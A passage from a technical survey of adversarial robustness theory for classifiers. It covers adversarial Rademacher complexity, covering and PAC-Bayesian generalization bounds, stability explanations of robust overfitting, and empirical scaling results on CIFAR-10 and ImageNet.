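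The output can be far from robust. For example, the sign of a product of 100 independent Gaussian features changes whenever one of them crosses zero. At r = 0.01, this classifier has a boundary volume of 55%, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace through the origin. Lange and Vasilyan therefore add three steps:

1. They fit the polynomial under constraints on its noise sensitivity, which measures how much its value changes under random perturbations. They also limit the share of inputs at which it changes a lot. These constraints are convex, and a polynomial that approximates the best halfspace satisfies them.
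2. They convert the polynomial's values into labels. A random threshold gives good accuracy and noise sensitivity on average, but possibly no single threshold gives both. They prove that a mixture of four thresholds does, divide the space into four slabs along a random direction, and use one threshold in each. Using only four slabs keeps the added boundary small.
3. They smooth the result. If random perturbations of an input usually change its label, the classifier switches that label.

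The resulting classifier has ordinary risk within order ε of the best halfspace's and a boundary volume of order r + ε. The running time and sample size are still about p^(1/ε²), so robustness adds at most logarithmic factors to the exponent. The guarantee is weaker than the agnostic one in that its upper bound on robust risk, ordinary risk plus boundary volume, includes a term of order r that doesn't shrink with more data.

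"Efficient" here means polynomial in p for a fixed ε. At p = 100 and ε = 0.1, p^(1/ε²) is 10^200. A proper learner's output would automatically have the small boundary volume, but the best proper learner that Lange and Vasilyan cite works only for Gaussian inputs and takes time p^O(1/ε⁴).

The fixed form of the output also lets a user check a classifier trained by an untrusted company. If every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart, then there is a deterministic test that rejects every input at which the classifier isn't robust. When the company has followed the algorithm, the test accepts all but a fraction of order r + ε of inputs. The user must still trust the company's claim about accuracy.

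## What do Rademacher bounds say about linear models and neural networks?

For halfspaces with norm balls, v is p + 1 at every radius, so adding an adversary doesn't change the VC bound on the gap between robust training error and robust test error. But measured gaps can be much larger under attack, as with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy was nearly perfect on the training set and 47% on the test set. Rademacher bounds usually depend on the size of the weights, rather than the number of weights as VC bounds usually do, and they grow with r.

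### Margins under attack

Let a predictor f output a real number whose sign is the predicted label. Its margin on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the label is right. Its worst margin is the smallest value of y·f(z) over all z in U(x). For a class F of predictors, the Rademacher complexity of the margins is

Rad(F) = E sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ),

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The adversarial Rademacher complexity, Rad_r(F), uses worst margins at radius r instead. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, introduced it at the same time as Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh.

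Fix γ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F has a robust risk of at most

(share of training examples with worst margin ≤ γ) + (2/γ)·Rad_r(F) + 3√(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

The proof replaces the count of errors with the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above γ, and linear in between. Because the linear part has slope 1/γ, the loss can multiply the complexity by at most 1/γ. A larger γ therefore shrinks the second term, but more training examples fall short of the required margin. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is only 0.022, so the bound depends almost entirely on the first two.

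### The linear case

Let f(x) = w·x, where the ℓs norm of w is at most W, and let the adversary change each entry of x by up to r. The worst margin is y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁, as in the last section, so

Rad_r(F) = (1/n) E sup over w of [w·Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ − r‖w‖₁ Σ σᵢ].

The first part alone gives Rad(F). The second works like an extra feature that equals r on every example and has weight −‖w‖₁. It gives the class one more way to match random signs. The signs add up to about ±√n, and the ℓ1 norm of w can be as large as W·p^(1−1/s), so

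Rad_r(F) ≤ Rad(F) + rW·p^(1−1/s) / √n.

Yin and colleagues also proved that Rad_r(F) is at least Rad(F) and at least a constant times the added term, so the upper bound is tight up to a constant. The added term grows as √p when the limit is on the Euclidean norm (s = 2) and does not depend on p when the limit is on the ℓ1 norm (s = 1).

For CIFAR-10, p = 3,072, n = 50,000 and r = 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first row of the table assumes a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5.

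| Limit on the weights | Ordinary complexity, at most | Added by the adversary, at most |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | 0.124 W | 0.0078 W |
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | 0.019 W | 0.00014 W |

The rows can't be compared directly, because W limits a different norm in each. A weight vector spread evenly over all the pixels has an ℓ1 norm 55 times its Euclidean norm, so the ℓ1 limit helps only when most of the weight is on a few pixels.

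In the first row the adversary adds about 6%, which is r divided by the typical pixel value. This ratio would be the same at any resolution, because the Euclidean length of an image also grows as √p. The dependence on dimension appears only when the inputs keep a fixed length as p grows. The adversary has a much larger effect on the training margins. If the weights are spread evenly and ‖w‖₂ = 1, it lowers every margin by r√p = 1.74, which affects the first term of the bound.

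When there are K classes and each class's weight vector has norm at most W, Yin and colleagues' bound multiplies the term the adversary adds by K^1.5. For CIFAR-10's ten classes and Euclidean norms, the adversary then adds up to 0.49 W/γ to the bound on robust risk, compared with 0.016 W/γ for two classes.

They tested the linear theory on 1,000 MNIST images at a time. To vary p, they resized the images to 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels and rescaled the pixel values so that each image kept its Euclidean length. The gap between robust training and test error grew with p and shrank when they added a penalty on the ℓ1 norm. The penalty also shrank the gap for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. These results agree with the bounds, although a penalty can also reduce the gap by raising the training error. The lower bound on Rad_r(F) concerns the worst gap over the whole class, so the trained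 classifier may have a smaller one.

Pranjal Awasthi, Natalie Frank and Mehryar Mohri extended the linear analysis in 2020 to adversaries with a limit on any ℓa norm. The adversary then subtracts r times the dual norm of w, and the added term is of order

rW·max(1, p^(1 − 1/s − 1/a)) / √n.

The factor in p is 1 whenever 1/s + 1/a ≥ 1, which includes the case where the adversary and the limit on w are both Euclidean.

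### Why the usual network proof breaks

A network with L layers computes W_L ρ(W_{L−1} ρ(… ρ(W₁x))), where the W_j are weight matrices and ρ is an activation function such as the ReLU, max(t, 0). Suppose the Frobenius norm of each W_j (the root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most M_j. The usual proof bounds the network's Rademacher complexity by removing one layer at a time. The complexity with the last layer is at most 2M_L times the complexity without it, and after L − 1 such steps only a linear model is left. The resulting bound is of order B·2^L·M/√n, where B is the largest Euclidean length of an input and M is the product of the M_j. A later refinement reduced 2^L to √L.

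Every step of this proof evaluates the smaller network on the same training inputs. Under attack, the relevant inputs are the worst perturbed ones, which depend on all the layers. Take a positive example at x = 0 with r = 1 and a network f(z) = a·ρ(z) + b·ρ(−z), whose first layer is fixed.

| Last layer (a, b) | f(z) | Worst z | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | z | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −z | 1 | −1 |
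| (1, 1) | \|z\| | 0 | 0 |

Removing the last layer leaves a network evaluated at points that an adversary chose to attack the full network. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that the two sides of the recursion then refer to different samples.

An adversary also makes the Rademacher complexity of neural networks depend more strongly on the input dimension p. Yin and colleagues studied networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms with a product of at most R, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. They proved that an ℓ∞ adversary adds at least order rR√(p/n) to the complexity of these networks. Comparable bounds without an adversary depend only logarithmically on p.

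### Surrogate losses

One way round the problem is to bound a different loss. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite programme due to Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. It gives an upper limit on how far any ℓ∞ attack can shift the difference between two class scores. This limit depends on the weights and r but not on x. The surrogate therefore subtracts the same amount from every margin, as r‖w‖₁ does in the linear case, and the standard proof applies again. The adversary adds

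2r·b₁b₂ / (γ√n)

to the bound, where b₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights and b₂ limits a norm of the second layer. The only dependence on p is a logarithm in the ordinary part of the bound.

Khim and Loh handled deeper networks with a "tree transform", which turns f into another network whose ordinary loss at x is at least the adversarial loss of f. Both surrogates are at least as large as the adversarial loss, so both bounds limit the robust risk. But the bounds use the surrogate's training error, which can be much higher than the robust training error, so a small complexity term doesn't guarantee that robust training and test error are close.

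In 2021 Qingyi Gao and Xiao Wang studied the loss under the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step along the signs of the loss's gradient. This loss lies below the true adversarial loss, so a bound on it does not limit the loss under stronger attacks. Their bound also assumes that the gradient's norm is at least some κ > 0, and grows without limit as κ approaches zero.

### Covering the weights

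For the true adversarial loss, Awasthi and colleagues worked out enough about the optimal attack on a two-layer network to prove a bound of order

(B + r)·M₁M₂·√(h·p·log n) / √n

for h hidden units. This approach doesn't extend easily to deeper networks, because nobody has a usable formula for the worst perturbation.

Xiao and colleagues avoid needing one by bounding the covering number, which is the number of functions needed for every function in the class to be within a given distance of one of them. To cover the worst margins, they compare two networks f and g at the same example. Suppose g has the smaller worst margin and reaches it at z. The worst margin of f is at most its margin at z, so the two worst margins differ by at most the difference between the margins of f and g at z. They call z an intermediate adversarial example. In the table above, the worst margins of the functions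 z and |z| differ by 1, and the functions themselves differ by 2 at the intermediate example, −1.

The rest of the proof replaces the layers of f with those of g one at a time. If two versions of layer j are within δ_j of each other, swapping them changes the output by at most (B + r)·M·δ_j/M_j, at every point of U(x). The proof therefore never has to know where z is. It only has to cover the weight matrices, and the number of matrices needed for this is a standard result. For Euclidean attacks and activations of slope at most 1, the bound is

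Rad_r(F) ≤ 24(B + r)·M·√(N log(3L)) / √n,

where N is the number of weights.

An ℓ∞ adversary multiplies this by √p, with B now the largest pixel value. The extra factor disappears if the limits are placed on the ℓ1 norms of each matrix's rows, but N still includes the number of first-layer weights, which is proportional to p. Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order (B + r)·M/√n for one choice of activation and data, by making the network linear. The product of norms is therefore unavoidable for worst margins, but the dependence on depth and width remains an open question.

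It is avoidable for the loss. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, so for Euclidean attacks the same cover of the weights also gives a bound of order

√(N·log(L(B + r)M/γ) / n),

in which the norms appear only inside a logarithm. When M/γ is huge, this second bound is far smaller.

### PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian proofs measure how much random noise the trained weights can tolerate. They fix a prior distribution over weights before seeing the data, then add Gaussian noise to the trained weights. The noise must be small enough that, with probability at least 1/2, no output changes by γ/4 or more on any allowed input. The test error then exceeds the share of training margins below γ by at most

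4√((KL + log(6n/δ)) / (n − 1)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the noisy weights are from the prior. A network that tolerates more noise has a smaller KL.

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, trace how this method reached robust learning. In 2018 Farnia, Zhang and Tse bounded the error under particular attacks, such as a single gradient step. Their bound again needs gradients of length at least κ, and it contains an extra factor that grows with r/κ and with the spectral norms. In 2023 Xiao, Sun and Luo removed that factor and covered every Euclidean attack. A perturbed input is just another input, of length at most B + r, so the noise condition can include it from the start. Their bound on the gap is of order

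(B + r)·L·√(h log(Lh))·S·√(Σ (‖W_j‖_F / ‖W_j‖₂)²) / (γ√n),

apart from a small term in δ. Here h is the width, S is the product of the spectral norms ‖W_j‖₂, and ‖W_j‖_F is the Frobenius norm. For an ℓ∞ adversary, r√p can take the place of r, because the ℓ∞ ball fits inside a Euclidean ball of that radius.

Jin and colleagues let the noise in different weights be correlated. Their bound has a term −log det R for each layer, where R is the correlation matrix of the noise, and a factor that grows with the largest eigenvalues of related matrices. If every weight's noise has the same variance, the term and the factor are both smallest when the noise is uncorrelated, and the bound then has the same form as the 2023 one. Anyone proving such a bound can choose the noise freely, so it is hard to call the new bound tighter. Jin and colleagues use it to motivate a training penalty on correlations,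 which improved robustness in their experiments.

| Bound | Loss it controls | Weight norms | Depth and width | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ℓ∞ (Yin and colleagues) | true | ℓs norm of w | – | p^(1−1/s) |
| One hidden layer, ℓ∞ (Yin and colleagues) | surrogate | ℓ1 norm of first layer, times b₂ | log h | log p |
| Two layers, Euclidean (Awasthi and colleagues) | true | M₁M₂ | √h | √p |
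| Deep, Euclidean (Xiao and colleagues) | true | product of Frobenius norms | √(N log L) | through N |
| Deep, Euclidean, PAC-Bayesian (2023) | true | product of spectral norms, times a sum of ratios | L√(h log(Lh)) | none |

The choice of norm can matter more than the powers of L and h. Suppose each of five layers has a 100 × 100 weight matrix that stretches every vector by the same factor. Each matrix's Frobenius norm is ten times its spectral norm, so the product of the five Frobenius norms is 100,000 times the product of the spectral norms. Ignoring constants, the covering bound is about 10,000 times the PAC-Bayesian bound.

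### Do adversarially trained networks have larger weights?

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 convolutional networks of the standard VGG design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network, they divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by γ, the 5th percentile of the training margins. For adversarially trained networks, they measured these margins under a PGD attack. The ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The errors below are for a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255.

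| Training | Test images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unaltered | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Adversarial | unaltered | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The ordinary network fails on every attacked image, in training and testing alike, so its robust gap is zero.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise from 10 to 26 points to larger weight norms. That fits the bounds, though the evidence is a correlation. Weight norms can't explain the rise from 26 to 59 points, because both rows describe the same network with the same weights. For this rise, Xiao and colleagues point to the other factors in their bound, which are larger than those in the best bound without an adversary. But most of that difference comes from the width and depth terms that the covering proof introduces. The adversary enters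 the bound through the factor B + r, which it raises by just 3% when pixel values go up to 1.

Xiao and colleagues also changed the weights directly by increasing weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. The norms fell and the robust gap narrowed, but training error rose. At a weight decay of 0.009, both training and test errors reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The smallest product of norms in these adversarial runs was 6.0 × 10¹², still three times the 1.9 × 10¹² of ordinary training. They suggest that networks with small weights may be unable to fit the attacked training images, but they haven't tested this at scale. With products this large, their bound is too loose to predict actual error rates.

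### Bounds from optimal transport

Two papers from 2026 work with distances between distributions instead of layers. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) let the learner choose any classifier that outputs class probabilities. The adversary may move inputs any distance but incurs a penalty that rises steeply, such as (distance/r)² per input. The learner finds the best robust classifier for the training sample. Kim and Kwon proved that this classifier's excess adversarial risk is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn the sample's distribution into the true one.

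This bound contains no weights, depth or width, but for data of dimension p ≥ 3 it shrinks only as n^(−1/p). With 3,072 dimensions, halving it requires 2^3072 times as much data. If the data have bounded support and a lower effective dimension k, the rate improves to n^(−1/k), but even with k = 30, each halving requires about a billion times as much data.

Their method requires the smooth cost because a hard limit at r can make the lowest possible risk jump. For example, suppose three equally likely classes are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each point by at most 1 in total across both coordinates. It can move all three to the origin, so every classifier has a risk of at least 2/3. If the third point starts slightly farther left, the adversary can move only the first two to the same point, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3.

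Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, concludes that the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity need not grow with depth, width or the diameter of the data. The adversarial loss on an example is the ordinary loss plus the increase the adversary can cause. If no network's loss changes by more than Λ per unit of distance, that increase is at most Λr, and so is the difference between the two complexities. Chu refines this bound using the smallest concave function that lies above the increase at every distance, which also works for losses with no finite Λ. Unlike the linear term rW·p^(1−1/s)/√n, Λr doesn't shrink as n grows. It can also still grow with depth, since the usual estimate of Λ for a deep network is the product of the layers' norms.

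## Does algorithmic stability explain robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting happens within a single training run, while the architecture, training set and adversary stay the same. Capacity-based bounds are the same for all networks of a given size and weight norm, so they do little to explain why robust test error rises late in training. Stability bounds instead track the training algorithm step by step. The best-known stability bounds for adversarial training grow with the perturbation radius and the length of training, as does the measured gap between robust training and test error, but they don't explain when robust test error starts to rise.

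### The best network comes in the middle of training

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks against PGD attacks on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, they trained a large network (a Wide ResNet) for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop in learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so ordinary accuracy alone would not have shown the decline in robustness.

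| Dataset | Change allowed per pixel value | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet run started from a trained network that others had released, and its final error varied by several points from epoch to epoch. The SVHN run started with a learning rate ten times lower, and robust test error began to rise before the learning rate was first reduced. Smoother learning-rate schedules on CIFAR-10 also led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse.

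These results changed the ranking of training methods. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached a robust error of 42.3% on CIFAR-10. TRADES, a 2019 method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, had a reported robust error of 43.4% with the same architecture and attack, which had looked like a large improvement over plain PGD training. That figure also came from an early checkpoint, and it rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end.

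Choosing a checkpoint by its test error misuses the test set, but choosing by error on 1,000 held-out training images worked almost as well. The next table compares this method with other remedies for robust overfitting in a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Cutout blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
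|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Self-training with 500,000 extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only self-training clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it. Excess capacity is an unlikely cause of robust overfitting, because wider networks had lower robust test error both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training, although the gap between the two remained.

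Later experiments have reproduced the curve. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) reports it with a weaker, three-step attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) reports the best checkpoint at epoch 108 of 200, and much milder overfitting at r = 2/255 than at 8/255. There are now more alternatives to early stopping. Wei and colleagues cite knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the class probabilities of a teacher network, as raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% and reducing the decline.

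### Replacing one training example

An algorithm is s-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes its expected loss on any test example by at most s. The expected gap between test and training loss is then also at most s. To see why, let z be a training example and z′ a fresh one. The expected test loss is the expected loss at z′ of a network trained with z. The expected training loss is the expected loss at z of a network trained with z, which by symmetry equals the expected loss at z′ of a network trained with z′ instead. The two networks' training sets differ in only one example, so their expected losses at z′ differ by at most s.

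Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer used algorithmic stability in 2016 to analyse stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one random example at a time. For losses that are convex in the weights, they assumed that the gradient has length at most G and that the loss is smooth, meaning the gradient changes by at most β times any change in the weights. They then compared two runs of the algorithm that make the same random choices on training sets differing in one example.

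- With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both sets contain. If the step size α is at most 1/β, such a step can't move the two weight vectors further apart.
- With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2αG.

After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2αGT/n. Since the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, the gap is at most

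2G²αT / n.

With enough data, this stays small even for long training runs.

### Why the maximum breaks the argument

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss over U(x), and a maximum of smooth functions can have kinks. Take a model with one weight θ, the squared loss (θx − y)², and the example x = 0, y = 1. With perturbation radius r = 0.5, the adversary moves x to −0.5 when θ is positive and to 0.5 when θ is negative. The adversarial loss is therefore (1 + 0.5|θ|)², whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at θ = 0. Suppose two runs are at θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01. A gradient step of size 0.1 on this example takes them to about −0.09 and 0.09. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to about 0.18, even though both used the same example.

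Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, applied an existing bound for non-smooth convex losses, under which the distance between the runs is at most of order

αG√T + αGT/n.

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. They also constructed a smooth loss whose adversarial version produces a distance of order α√T once T reaches n, so a tighter general analysis can't remove the term. Very small steps would control it, but the recommended choice of T = n² and α = n^(−3/2) would require 2.5 billion steps for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Rice and colleagues' runs took about 78,000 steps, each on a batch of 128 images.

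The first term also doesn't contain r, so it is the same for an adversary too weak to matter. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, fixed this with a condition between smooth and non-smooth. A loss is η-approximately smooth if its gradients at two weight vectors differ by at most

β · (distance between the weight vectors) + η.

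For the adversarial loss, η = 2Kr, where K is the most that the original loss's gradient can change per unit of change in the input. The factor 2r arises because the adversary's worst inputs for the two weight vectors both lie within r of x, so they are at most 2r apart. In the one-weight example, K = 2 near θ = 0, so η = 2, which equals the jump in slope.

Each step can now add αη to the distance even when the two runs use the same example. The expected gap is therefore at most

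GηαT + 2G²αT/n.

The first term is new. It grows with the perturbation radius, the step size and the number of steps, and vanishes when r = 0. The 2022 paper also proves that, for some losses, the distance between the runs is at least of order ηα√T + GαT/n.

### The bound and the training curve

To bound the excess of the final test loss over the lowest possible one, Xiao and colleagues added the error from incomplete training. If D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, the sum is at most

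GηαT + 2G²αT/n + D²/(αT) + G²α.

Early in training the third term dominates and falls. Later the first term takes over and rises, which gives the same shape as the measured curve. The bound is lowest when

αT = D / √(Gη + 2G²/n).

If G = K = 1, n = 50,000 and r = 8/255, then η is 0.063 and 2G/n is 0.00004. The best stopping time is then about 40 times earlier than without an adversary. In experiments with a fixed learning rate, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, roughly in proportion to T at small radii and to √T at large ones.

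The match is weaker under the usual schedule, where the step size varies and αT becomes the sum of all the step sizes. With a step size of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 50 and 0.001 for 50, that sum reaches 95% of its final value by epoch 100. Nearly all the growth in the bound therefore comes before the first drop in step size, whereas on CIFAR-10 the overfitting comes after it. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit, but the bound doesn't explain why the overfitting comes after the drop.

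The older bound also applies to these convex losses, and its term αG√T is smaller than αηT once T exceeds (G/η)². With the numbers above, that happens after about 250 steps, ignoring constant factors, so the smaller of the two upper bounds does not depend on r for most of a normal training run.

More data also hardly affects the bound. With these numbers, the excess at the best stopping time is about 0.5D plus G²α, even for infinite n. Yet in Rice and colleagues' experiments, extra images lowered the best robust error from about 47% to 40%. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) averages over the data distribution instead of taking the worst case, but as Tian and Mao point out, its bound doesn't approach zero as n grows either.

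### Smoothing the loss

If kinks cause the instability, smoothing them should reduce it. Xing and colleagues added small random noise to the weights and the inputs at each step, so that training rarely lands on a kink. They proved that the noise improves stability for linear and logistic regression, and found that it narrowed the gap for deep networks on CIFAR-10.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed the η term altogether. Their method keeps a second weight vector u and minimises

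(average adversarial loss at w) + (λ/2) · ‖w − u‖²

over both w and u, for a fixed λ > 0. The best w and u are equal, so the penalty doesn't change the solution. For fixed u, the penalty holds w in place, and replacing one example moves the best w by at most 2G/(λn). As a function of u alone, the minimum over w is smooth, so the 2016 argument works again. In practice, the algorithm takes some ordinary training steps on w, moves u part of the way towards w, and repeats. The gap is then of order G²αT/n for convex losses, if the steps on w come close enough to the minimum.

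On CIFAR-10, this largely prevented the late fall in robust test accuracy, but a wide gap between training and test accuracy remained. The 2024 paper attributes the fall to instability and the remaining gap to a shortage of data. Averaging the weights during training, a common technique, resembles the update of u and halves the bound on the gap in the 2022 analysis.

Tian and Mao attribute the problem to the attack. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the loss's gradient, so a tiny change in the weights can reverse the perturbation, as it did at θ = 0. They proved that if the perturbation changes only gradually with the weights, the gap shrinks as 1/n. However, their bound for non-convex losses also contains a factor of at least 2^T, which makes it useless for real training runs. When they replaced the sign with a smoother function, the gap narrowed, but the attack became weaker.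 Networks trained on it could remain vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on the training images, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the networks fit those images less well.

*Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) compares ordinary adversarial training with free adversarial training, which needs less computation and updates the perturbations and the weights simultaneously. Its bounds suggest that free training may have the smaller generalization gap.

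### Many learners, and losses that aren't convex

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the analysis to m agents that each hold N examples. At every step, each agent takes a gradient step on its own data and then averages its weights with its neighbours'. For convex losses, the gap is at most

2G(Kr + G/(mN)) · αT.

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the one that contains r. In logistic regression experiments with ten agents and ten examples per agent, the gap grew with r and T. The gap was also smaller when all the agents could communicate than when they worked alone. The bound is the same for every network of agents, so it doesn't capture this difference.

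The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights. The 2022 paper has a bound for non-convex losses, but it requires step sizes that shrink as 1/(βt), where t is the step number, and it still grows in proportion to T. If the loss is instead strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least at some fixed rate γ, the bound is

Gη/γ + 2G²/(γn),

which doesn't grow with T at all. Whether the theory predicts a decline over time therefore depends on assumptions about the shape of the loss.

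Zhang and colleagues applied the non-convex bound to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Their η includes a constant that remains when r = 0, so it doesn't isolate the adversary's effect. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* covers two-layer networks with smooth activations and makes no assumptions about the data distribution. There are no comparable results for deep networks yet.

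### Other explanations

Fitting the attacked training images perfectly needn't be harmful. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, constructed infinitely many large networks that fit such images perfectly and still have low robust test error, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough. This leaves open why training finds worse networks, and several explanations focus on the data instead of the smoothness of the loss.

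One is label noise. Adversarial training gives every point of U(x) the label of x, even where the perturbation has made the image more ambiguous, and a network that fits those labels exactly is fitting noise. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a related result for predictors with numerical outputs and squared loss. If noise alone causes an average loss of σ², the training loss on clean inputs is t, and the prediction changes by at most M per unit of distance, then the robust gap is at least

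σ² − (√t + Mr)².

With σ² = 0.25, t = 0.01 and Mr = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. But this lower bound is largest at r = 0, where it is 0.24. It shows that fitting noise creates a gap, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training.

Chen Liu and colleagues offered another explanation in 2021. They argued that robust test error rises because the network eventually fits the most difficult training images, from which it learns little that applies to new ones. In 2022, Chaojian Yu and colleagues compared the losses of individual examples and instead attributed the rise to some examples that the network already fits well. The two explanations imply removing or changing different examples.

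Wei and colleagues propose that networks stop using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps rule out cats and frogs, but it also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have, which are easier to attack.

To test this, they measured how much each feature contributes to the correct class's score on attacked test images, and how similar these contributions are between classes. The similarity rose until the best checkpoint and fell afterwards, across several datasets, architectures and types of perturbation. The fall was larger at larger r. With knowledge distillation, where the teacher can give an image of a car some probability of being a truck, both the similarity and the robust accuracy changed little after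 the best checkpoint.

This evidence is mostly correlational, since many other things change in the network between epochs 108 and 200. Distillation doesn't separate the explanations either, because softer labels also reduce the penalty for not fitting noisy ones. The effect of the radius doesn't separate them because a larger r increases η, makes more labels doubtful and makes shared features harder to keep.

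## How much of the theory applies to practical deep networks?

RobustBench is the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers and tests them with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary networks. To provide current figures to set against the theorems, the table shows the most robust model on each dataset under ℓ∞ attacks and the best accuracy of any ordinary network on unaltered images.

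| Dataset | Change allowed per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, and stronger ones may exist outside it. Progress has still been large. In 2018, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.6% on ImageNet with a vision transformer.

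When a network trains for many epochs on only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, almost all of its robust error is on test images. The 19-layer network of Xiao and colleagues misclassified 0.02% of attacked training images and 58.92% of attacked test images. The top networks on the leaderboard get much of their advantage from additional data.

### More data, larger networks

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight network designs with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images each. The images came from generative models of varying quality. For a network with N parameters and n training images, they fitted the test loss under attack with

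A/N^α + B/n^β + E,

where B and the floor E depend on image quality. When the synthetic images are good, the formula recommends increasing N and n at about the same rate as the computing budget grows. The previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its budget. A network with 79 million parameters and more training images used the same amount of computation and scored about a point higher, at 71.6%. Their largest run used 500 million training samples and reached 73.7%. The current leader applies a post-training method called MeanSparse to a network of the same design.

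The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Average human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.5%, assuming people would correctly label every image that the network got right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Excluding these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%. The study is small and the attack targeted the network rather than people, but the results suggest that the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions of risk disagree on about 7% of CIFAR-10's test images at the standard radius.

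In the runs that the formula is based on, networks trained on almost every image only once. Each new batch was therefore fresh test data from the generative model, so training error could not be much lower than test error. A shortage of data then leads to a high loss on all images, and comparing training with test error no longer reveals the shortage.

Scale also helps text classifiers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation adversarial training needs to reduce a strong attack's success rate on a spam classifier to 10%. This computation grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pretraining computation grew faster, so adversarial training took about 0.3% of the pretraining computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

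### The theorems' assumptions in a training run

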